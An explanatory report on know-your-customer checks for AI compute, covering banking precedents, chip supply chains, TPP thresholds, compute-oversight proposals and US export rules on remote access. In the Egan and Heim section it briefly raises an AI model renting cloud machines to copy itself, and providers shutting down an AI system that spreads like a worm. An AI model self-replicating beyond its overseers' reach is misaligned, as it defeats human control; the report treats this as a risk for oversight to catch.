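# Know-your-customer checks for AI compute, and whether a verified credential can replace repeated checks

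## What a customer check is and how AI compute is sold

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is the work a seller does to establish who a customer is, who owns and controls it, and what it wants the product for, and to keep that information current. Banks have done this for decades. More recently, researchers and US officials have tried to extend the practice to AI compute, the computing power companies use to train and run AI models. Companies either buy compute as chips and servers or rent it by the hour. Since November 2026, an interim rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has made these checks a practical necessity for companies that ship advanced AI chips to data centers abroad.

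A company that needs a lot of compute often gets it from several sellers, and each has reason to ask much the same questions. A reusable credential, which is a digitally signed statement of what one check found, would avoid some of this repetition because the customer could show it to every seller. Whether sellers can safely rely on it depends on which findings hold from one seller to the next, and for how long.

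### The four parts of a bank's check

The international standard for banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its forty Recommendations, to which FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* is a companion, serve as the common basis for fighting money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation, and the FATF calls on all countries to put them into effect. Recommendation 10 sets out four things a bank must do with a customer:

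1. Identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents or data. A company name typed into a form is only identification. Verification starts when the bank looks the company up in a government register.
2. Identify the beneficial owner, the person who in the end owns or controls the company, whatever names stand between, and take reasonable steps to verify that as well.
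3. Understand the purpose and intended nature of the business relationship.
4. Keep watching. The bank compares what the customer does with what it knows about the customer, and keeps its records up to date.

Finding the beneficial owner tends to be the hard part, because one company can own another through a third in a different country. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has treated someone as a beneficial owner if they hold at least 25 percent of the company or exercise substantial control over it. Someone with 5 percent of the shares and the power to dismiss the board can therefore qualify.

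The FATF cannot fine banks, so enforcement falls to national governments. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the PATRIOT Act, requires banks to check their customers, and FinCEN enforces it. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim (2023) drew on this history when they proposed a similar scheme for compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

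Customers adapted too. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid a report split their money across accounts and days. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

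### From the chip designer to the tenant

A bank usually deals directly with the person or company it has to check, but an AI chip passes through many parties before anyone computes with it, and each party mostly knows only those it deals with directly.

Nvidia is the leading designer of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures its chips, and specialist firms may package and test them. TSMC knows whose design it is making and how many chips were ordered, but it has little reason to know who will end up with them. Nvidia then sells the chips to server makers, which build them into servers, commonly with eight GPUs each, or into whole racks of 72. Nvidia may well know the final buyer's name on a large order, but may know only the server maker's on a small one.

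Some servers are sold directly to data centers and others through distributors. A distributor sees a purchase order, a payment and a delivery address, but the buyer may be a trading company that plans to resell the servers. This is probably the weakest point in the supply chain, because an ordinary sale doesn't oblige the buyer to say where the servers went next.

The operator of a data center may own the machines in it, or may only rent out floor space, power and cooling to someone who does. An operator that only rents out space knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the racks draw, but generally not who logs in. A cloud provider rents out the computing itself. When it rents raw capacity over a network and leaves the customer to install its own software, the product is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider sees the customer's account and payments, the internet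 addresses the customer connects from, the number and type of chips, how the customer wants them networked, and the hours of use.

The compute provider does not necessarily see what the chips are computing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which Egan and Heim say makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. Even without this feature, training a model and running a finished one both take a lot of compute, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside.

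There may also be a reseller between the provider and the final user, which buys capacity in bulk and sells it in smaller amounts. The provider then deals with one large customer and may know nothing about the reseller's customers. The final user, called the tenant, is the company whose programs run on the machines. Even the tenant may be working for someone else, for instance by training a model for a client. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule extends to that client.

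The biggest cloud companies fill several of these roles themselves. Where the roles are separate, the chip seller is usually several contracts away from the party whose identity matters. Under the new rule, BIS expects the seller to obtain the checks a data center runs on its own customers, which means, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that the seller "must know its customer's customers."

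### Measuring a chip

Export rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and the EAR's number is total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the results still differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers sometimes quote a faster "sparse" speed,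 which a chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but TPP uses only the slower, dense speed.

Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying it by 8 gives the TPP, 15,832. This is more than three times the 2023 rule's main control threshold of 4,800.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which according to National Law Review corresponds to 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

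TPP measures how fast chips can run but not for how long, so working out how much computing a customer has done also requires the hours of use. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, set 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold for reporting a training run to the government. At their 8-bit peak, 758 H100s would take a little over two years to perform that many operations. A customer can therefore be well over a limit on capacity while staying far below a limit on total use.

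### Selling once and renting by the hour

A sale gives the seller one moment at which to ask questions. A rental goes on for as long as the customer keeps paying, and the provider can ask again, or stop. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, compared the two on four points:

| What a control can reach | Chips, after a sale | Compute, during a rental |
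|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination, with no direct hold on where the chips go next | Yes, if the provider checks its users well enough |
| User | The first buyer only | Yes, through checks that continue during the contract |
| Use | Nothing | In part, since the volume of use hints at the scale of the project |
| Changing or ending access | Nothing | At any time |

Providers can measure a customer's total use with almost no extra work. They bill for chips by the hour, so they already have the figures needed to calculate it.

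The table slightly overstates how much control providers have over rented compute. A provider can cut off a customer's future use, but it cannot recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. The provider also sees how much compute a customer uses, but not what it is used for. A customer can lie when asked, and Egan and Heim concede that such statements are difficult to verify.

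Legal obligations can now continue after chips are sold. A foreign data center that already has covered chips may need BIS authorization if it begins using them to provide restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Whoever ignores this requirement faces a penalty, but the seller gains no way to turn off the chips.

Until recently the law was much stricter about chip sales than rentals. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and treats the new rule as a significant exception to it. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia. This is usually called remote access, which means using chips in someone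 else's data center without receiving them.

### One start-up and four sellers

A hypothetical start-up in Toronto trains speech models. Over a year, it rents GPUs from three cloud providers, because no single provider has enough available, and buys sixteen servers for its office from a distributor.

Suppose every seller makes a per-transaction check, meaning a fresh check for each purchase, contract or large expansion of use. All four ask for the certificate of incorporation, the list of directors, the shareholder register and the founders' passports. They also look the company up in the Canadian register and compare the names with sanctions lists. In June the start-up doubles its contract with one of the cloud providers, which repeats the whole check. That makes five checks, and most of the information in the five files is identical.

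With a reusable credential, one body, the issuer, checks the start-up's identity and ownership and signs the result. The start-up, called the holder, shows the credential to the four sellers, called the relying parties. Each seller confirms that the signature is genuine and that the issuer has not revoked the credential (declared it invalid before its expiry date). Each seller must still ask some questions itself. The distributor needs to know where the servers will be installed. The cloud providers already know where their machines are, but they need to know how many chips the start-up wants and what for, and they have to monitor whether its use matches its answer.

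Now suppose that in September a company in Shanghai buys 60 percent of the start-up. Under repeated checks, one seller finds out at the next transaction if it looks at the shareholder register again, and the other three may not know for months. With a credential, an issuer that hears of the purchase can revoke the credential, and all four sellers can know the same day if they check its status. But if the issuer misses the purchase, all four rely on the same outdated statement, and each has less reason to check for itself.

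Neither method shows how much compute a customer rents across clouds. If each cloud rents the start-up 300 H100s, each sees about 4.7 million TPP. The total is 14.2 million, but no cloud can see that from its own records alone. A customer could deliberately split its rentals this way to stay under a limit, much as bank customers once split their deposits.

### Three reasons to check

What a seller should ask also depends on what the check is for. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) found three aims in one rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies in January 2024.

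One aim of customer checks was to stop criminals and foreign intelligence services from running hacking campaigns on rented American servers. It dates from an executive order of January 2021, which followed the SolarWinds breach, when operators linked to Russia got into US government networks. For this aim, the seller needs to know who is really behind an account, so the useful facts are names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The amount of compute hardly matters, because a hacker may need only one cheap server with no AI chip, and a check limited to large customers would miss him.

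Another purpose was to enforce export controls. The relevant facts are where the customer and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) are headquartered, for whom the customer is really computing, and how much TPP it can use. A provider may need a license to serve even an honest company with verified directors and a clean payment record.

The last aim was to let the government monitor frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. For a foreign customer's large training run, the 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to report the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Ownership matters little for this aim, since a company with entirely domestic owners can also train a dangerous model. Most of these facts have to come from the customer,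 as Allison and Triolo note, because a cloud company can see that a customer is using many chips but does not routinely learn how the customer tests its models for safety.

The facts also go out of date at different rates. A certificate of incorporation may stay accurate for decades and a list of owners until the next share sale, while a training plan can change in a week. In August the Toronto start-up would have passed an export-control check easily, but a government could not have learned from that file what the company was about to train.

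## What the proposals would have providers check

Proposals for checking compute customers mostly agree that a provider should find out who a customer is and who owns it, but they disagree about which customers to check. Egan and Heim would check anyone, American or foreign, who rents enough compute to train a frontier model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, focus on much the same customers and consider what a provider could do with the data it already holds. The US Commerce Department proposed checking every foreign customer of an American cloud, however small, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department require licenses for foreigners' use of rented chips. It contains no customer check, but a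 provider could hardly comply with the license requirements without knowing who its customers are.

| | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | Bureau of Industry and Security draft | U.S. House of Representatives bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces a check | Any customer above the threshold | The same, plus AI companies that use their own data centers | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Commerce would decide, among foreign users |
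| Amount of compute | Roughly what GPT-4 took to train, with regular reviews | Frontier-scale work | Any amount, even a free trial | No figure in the bill |
| Facts | Incorporation, managers, owners, purpose, pattern of use | Identity, type of workload, total compute | Name, address, payment, contact details, internet addresses, owners | Commerce would decide |
| Who hears of it | Commerce, about high-risk customers | Authorities, where a law requires it | Commerce, about large training runs and the provider's procedures | Commerce would decide |
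| If the customer refuses or fails | No compute above the threshold | The provider limits or ends access | No account, restricted use or closure, under the provider's own written plan | Commerce could withhold a license |

### A check for the largest customers

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced chips. Some members of Congress wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips, and a July 2023 bill would have prohibited support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau.

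Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would backfire because American cloud providers would lose market share, and Chinese developers would look for compute elsewhere or build their own, where the US could not see it. A Chinese company that rents a handful of chips gains little of strategic value, and the provider can cut it off if it starts renting thousands. They would therefore require a license only for large rentals to companies on the Entity List, a US government list of organizations that exporters may not freely supply.

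Egan and Heim's argument doesn't depend on China. Officials who know which companies rent the most compute also know whom to talk to about dangerous models, and can check whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises. They also argue that if a model tried to rent machines to copy itself onto, the check would show the provider that no legitimate legal entity was behind the account.

The check would begin at a set number of total operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the amount that went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. The provider can work out each customer's running total from its bills:

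total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Suppose the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a customer rented 10,000 H100s. At their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would reach the threshold in about 58 days. Egan and Heim want warnings before then, for instance at 50 and 80 percent, which would come after about 29 and 47 days. The provider could then finish the check before the customer reached the threshold, and a customer that reached it without completing the check would lose access. These figures are rough because chips usually run below their peak, and a project may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself, since developers make many trial runs.

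Egan and Heim also use a high threshold to answer a complaint banks have made for years, that customer checks are too expensive. Only a few customers would reach the threshold, and the providers able to serve them are companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which can afford a compliance department. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars already pass through a sales team, and the customer has already had to give most of the same documents to its bank.

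This reply was good in 2023, but it gets weaker over time if the threshold stays fixed. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would be 8 to 64 times larger after three years, and many more customers would cross the threshold. They want regular reviews for this reason, but a review could lower the threshold as well as raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, and doing so would bring in smaller providers.

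Customers above the threshold would have to provide extensive information, including proof of incorporation, the articles of association, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. For beneficial owners and key staff, the provider would also record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity document numbers. It would ask in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. The provider would then monitor for changes, such as use that looks like training when the customer had said it would only run finished models.

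Providers would keep records on most of these customers in case investigators needed them, and report only those that fit a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Signs of high risk would include being on a sanctions list, using money of unclear origin, and requesting far more compute than the leading models need. Some of the other signs seem weak, because many harmless companies send large amounts of data to China or have a director with a post at a Chinese research institute. Reporting all of these companies would make the few cases that matter harder to find.

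A customer that would not explain where its money came from could lose access to compute. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim want substantial fines for providers that deliberately ignore the scheme, and suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

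Any duty to monitor customers raises privacy concerns, because cloud companies promise to leave their customers' data alone. Egan and Heim expected a backlash if the rules required providers to inspect that data, and cited the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. They argued, as Heim and colleagues do in more detail, that a provider can use information it already has to learn the most useful facts, which are how much compute a workload has used and what type of workload it is.

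A provider's billing records show how much compute a customer uses. The provider has to infer the type of workload from the network layout and the hours of use, both of which it already knows. To train one large model, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, so the customer wants them close together on very fast connections and tends to keep them busy for weeks. A company that serves a finished model to the public can spread the work over smaller groups of chips, and its use rises and falls with demand.

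Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop methods for telling training from other work, but they list making those methods hard to fool as an unsolved problem. A customer could try to disguise training as ordinary service. For now, a provider can measure how much compute a customer uses and make an educated guess at the type of work.

Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell whether the customer used a particular kind of training data or tested its model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, confidential computing could let a customer prove one such detail while keeping everything else secret.

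The proposals give providers four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Airlines similarly verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding. Enforcement could mean denying compute to a developer that lacks a required license, or shutting down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Much of this would need new law, since no government issues such a license.

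Heim and colleagues also want the duties to cover compute that a company uses internally. Otherwise the rules would miss much of the most advanced research, which is done at or with the biggest cloud companies. The customer and the provider would then be the same company, so someone outside it would have to verify its compliance.

Foreign customers are a harder problem. A European ministry may not want an American company keeping records of the ministry's computing that the US government can request. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could hurt American providers' sales abroad, including to governments, and that AI developers could move to countries with looser rules. They recommend that many countries adopt the scheme together, with privacy standards that industry helps to write.

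Egan and Heim also put diplomacy first, starting with Japan and with Europe, which has about a quarter of the world's large data centers. They note that the US could threaten to withhold chips as a last resort. That might well make other governments cooperate, but it would do little to make them trust American cloud providers.

### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The January 2024 draft combined requirements from two executive orders. Order 13984 of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties for foreign resellers and required reports on AI training.

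Each American provider would first write a Customer Identification Program, which sets out how it identifies customers, verifies them and keeps the records. The Bureau of Industry and Security largely left the methods to providers, which could fit them to their size, products and risks. It defined the covered products very broadly, including free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not have to comply, so a foreign customer could presumably avoid the checks by renting from one of them.

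The provider would then collect data from every prospective customer, because it has to find out which ones are foreign. It would ask for contact and payment details, where the customer will use the service, and, for an organization, the names of its beneficial owners. It would also log the IP address, date and time whenever a foreign customer accesses the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. The minimum list also omits the purpose of the computing, so a bank would consider it incomplete.

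Customers found to be American, with only American beneficial owners, would face no further checks. The draft counts any company organized under US law as American and uses FinCEN's test for beneficial owners, including its 25 percent ownership threshold. If five foreign investors each owned 20 percent of a Delaware company run by an American, the provider could therefore treat the company as entirely American.

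For everyone else, the provider would verify identities through documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. For cases where it couldn't verify a customer, its written program would have to state when it refuses the account, what the customer may do in the meantime, and how a legitimate customer can correct a mistake. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Customers would also have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would verify its information again from time to time.

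Commerce asked for views in 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters thought identity checks would be pointless because capable hackers know how to get past them. Commerce would let providers update their methods as threats change, but this does little against a hacker with a good stolen identity. Other commenters worried that the checks would conflict with European privacy law. Commerce replied that the law either doesn't protect the information or allows its collection under an exemption.

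i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the draft. The group expected it to harm a wide range of companies, users who value their privacy, and ultimately national security.

The cost to small providers depends on how many companies the rule would cover, and Commerce didn't know. It counted 25 core providers, but allowed for as many as 1,837 companies if every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services. Its estimate of the yearly cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million. Commerce refused to exempt small companies, arguing that a hacker needs only one unguarded way in. It eased their burden somewhat by letting an American reseller adopt the program of the provider whose capacity it sells.

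Foreign resellers would need their own written programs, and the American provider would have ten days to hand one over if Commerce asked for it. A provider that learned a reseller was not carrying out its program would have to act, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. These reseller rules could have been the most demanding part of the draft, since they would make the provider responsible for checks on customers it never deals with.

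Providers would review their own programs and their resellers' once a year, and certify to Commerce that the programs were up to date. They would also report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and what they did about it. Deliberate violations could bring criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely lead to civil fines.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it followed good security practices against abuse. Some commenters objected that the exemption defeated the program's purpose. The exemption is reasonable if the goal is to catch hackers, because a provider that spots attacks quickly may not need a name and address for every account. It makes no sense for export controls, because a provider with excellent security could still rent chips to a company that is barred from having them.

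The draft had a separate reporting rule for AI training. A provider would have to report any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would send their reports through the provider. The draft set no compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed.

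Commerce also proposed a power to restrict or forbid accounts for a particular foreigner, or for customers in a whole country, if they heavily used American clouds for cyberattacks. Commenters warned that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. The draft would require the government to consider the damage to American providers before using this power, but Commerce could not stop customers from leaving in anticipation.

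President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction behind both the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The customer identification program kept its legal basis because it rests on a separate order, Order 13984. It is unclear whether the program will ever bind providers. Commerce designed it to catch hackers, and officials would learn little from it about who is training large models.

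### Passing a check from one seller to another

Each provider would normally do its own check under these schemes. An American reseller could adopt its supplier's procedures, but it would still have to identify its own customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted providers to keep customer records from third parties unless the law allowed sharing, so a provider could not freely pass its files to a competitor. A credential avoids some of this difficulty because the customer decides who sees it. The Bureau asked for comments on whether providers should accept digital identification and whether they could use privacy-protecting technology to verify customers. It also asked whether to refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

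Egan and Heim come closer to proposing a shared register, though for a different purpose. They want providers to share information so that a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a project among several clouds. American antitrust law may prevent such sharing, since it limits what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and ask for similar guidance on compute.

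They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The three cloud providers that each rent 300 chips to the Toronto start-up could use it to discover that they share a customer, then add up the start-up's total use.

The method only finds customers who appear under the same name on each cloud's list. If the start-up rented through three shell companies, each cloud would list a different name and the comparison would find nothing. Somebody has to trace each customer's owners first, and the clouds have to record the result in the same form. A reusable credential could help by giving each customer one identifier that all the clouds use. It could not replace the comparison, because the amount a customer rents from other clouds can change every day.

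Egan and Heim propose an intergovernmental body for compute, modeled on the FATF, that would align national rules and share information about risks. Without common rules, a seller in one country would have little reason to accept a check done in another.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would change the law under which BIS controls exports so that BIS could also control remote access. The U.S. House of Representatives defined remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

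The Commerce Department would decide almost everything else, including which chips and countries to cover and what a provider must ask. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval. The definition includes negligent access, which suggests that a provider could be penalized for never asking who its customer was. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability, but BIS could bar violators from providing remote access as well as from using it.

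NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan expects US authorities might have to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers and obtain licenses.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which McCormick's office said would close a national security gap (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but finds that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In February, supporters wrote to the Senate urging it to act (ARI, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee,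 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and had not passed the Senate by November 17, 2026 (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*).

Nvidia has nonetheless warned buyers that the Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to a CNBC report relayed by Mint. It also indicated that it would not sell chips to anyone who rents out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. To apply this limit, Nvidia needs to know where each buyer's tenants come from. The share changes whenever a buyer signs or loses a large tenant, so Nvidia would have to keep asking.

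BIS also acted before the Senate did. Its interim rule of November 16, 2026 requires overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Act could still matter. IAPS argues that it would clarify BIS's authority over rented compute, and a clearer law would make such rules harder to challenge in court.

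## What US export rules now require of chip sellers and data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on remote access on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main aim is to keep companies headquartered in countries of concern from training advanced AI models on American chips. BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

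Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the US tightened its controls on chip sales to China (National Law Review, 2026). Many of those chips went into data centers that rented computing to Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to manage where chips went. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce that rule, and BIS later clarified that some older chip controls still applied. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and replaces it with narrower controls aimed mostly at China.

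### When a seller needs a license

The new control is § 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license before it ships advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

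So a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as a restricted-country company, but a Singaporean company doesn't become one by having some engineers in Shanghai. The data center's nationality makes no difference, and WilmerHale points out that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run.

The control covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and associated software and technology. The EAR normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but BIS has removed that exemption for anyone who knows of the prohibited use, so a server maker cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product. The usual license exceptions don't apply either, and BIS decides applications case by case. It can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a license.

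Compute can also count when the data center's customer has no ownership ties to China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three such situations from the rule's preamble: the customer trains a model for a restricted-country company, takes part in training one, or provides one to it. Suppose a Japanese laboratory rents 1,000 H200s in Osaka to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. A check of the laboratory's identity and owners would find no connection to China, but the data center would be providing 15.8 million TPP for a restricted-country company.

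The third situation could be very broad. Many AI companies sell access to finished models over the internet, and some of their customers are presumably Chinese. If that counts as providing a model, a data center would have to ask its tenants about their sales as well as their training contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data center operators to need new contract terms with their tenants, and tenants to need new terms with their own customers.

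BIS exempts compute that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H200s abroad to recommend products to its customers, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to generate text or pictures. The data center would find it hard to verify how the retailer used the chips, because it can infer the type of workload only roughly from chip use and network traffic.

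### Counting the chips

Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also 15,832. The table shows what tenants from restricted countries could rent at one foreign data center.

| Restricted-country tenants | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant with 700 H200s | 11,082,400 | No |
| One tenant with 760 H200s | 12,032,320 | Yes |
| Two tenants with 400 H200s each | 6,332,800 each, 12,665,600 together | Only if the data center must add them together |

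The tenant with 700 chips can add 57 more of the same chips and stay below the threshold. If it adds newer B200s instead, at about 36,000 TPP each, the 26th puts it over the threshold. A data center operator therefore needs to know which chips each restricted-country tenant has, and to recalculate the total whenever a contract changes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not made clear whether the two tenants with 400 chips each count together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. Its summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply compute to "companies", and the plural suggests one total for all tenants. But the rule's purpose suggests counting them separately, since two unrelated tenants are not training a model together. Until BIS answers, a cautious data center operator would add the tenants' chips together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting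 GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that companies address the threshold and the counting method in their comments.

The count also covers "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a restricted-country tenant has 400 H200s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and the operator runs them as one cloud region, the total is 12.7 million TPP. If the sites work separately, each has 6.3 million TPP and neither needs a license on this ground.

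This seems to leave a large gap. A restricted-country company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 33 million TPP, while each operator stayed below the threshold. BIS might argue that the sites became linked if the tenant connected its machines across them, but an operator that sees only its own tenant and network would struggle to detect such a connection.

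Aggregate TPP doesn't account for how long chips are used. A tenant that rents 760 H200s for a weekend therefore appears to exceed the threshold, while one that runs 700 continuously for a year is under it, despite doing more than 150 times as much computing. Ignoring time makes the threshold easy to apply but a poor guide to who could train a large model.

The threshold is low by earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS guidance from May 2025 directed sellers' attention to data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ninety-five eight-chip H200 servers exceed the new threshold but draw only about one megawatt, so a seller that looked closely only at large sites would now miss many that exceed it.

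An older control, § 744.23, has since 2023 required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now explains that this includes exports to a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of total compute. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H200s in a small data center, it has only 4.7 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but the seller would need a license under the older control because the company has 60 percent of the compute. If it instead rents 760 H200s in a data center with 10,000, it has under 8 percent of the compute and triggers only the new control.

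Nvidia also uses half as the limit in its warning to buyers who rent their GPUs to Chinese companies. A seller that checked only for that limit would miss the tenant with 760 chips.

### What Note 3 asks of the seller

Not asking who rents the chips has never been a good defense for a seller. The license requirement depends on knowledge, but under the EAR knowledge includes awareness that something is very probably so, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can also have knowledge. Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1) weakens that defense further.

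To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The seller doesn't have to check those customers itself. Under Note 3, the information must cover both the data center's procedures and whether the checks found any customer under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a restricted country. The wording seems to let a data center report that finding without naming its customers, but a seller that receives only a "no" has little to show BIS if the answer turns out to be false.

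Whether a license is required depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but these checks must also find owners and controllers who are merely located in a restricted country. The wording of this requirement sets no minimum stake comparable to FinCEN's 25 percent. For example, a speech-recognition company headquartered in Bangkok might have no parent but have one investor in Shenzhen who holds 15 percent. Its compute would not normally count toward the threshold. The data center should still find the investor, and someone then has to decide whether he controls the company.

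The preamble says BIS wants checks this deep so that companies cannot avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. On that reading, the Bangkok company could count as a restricted-country company if the Shenzhen investor had the power to choose its board. Ownership also matters under the separate Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended that rule for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

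If the data center refuses or is unable to give enough information, the seller has a red flag, a sign of a possible violation that it must resolve before going ahead. Sellers have long had to deal with red flags, but this one is new in that it "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'".

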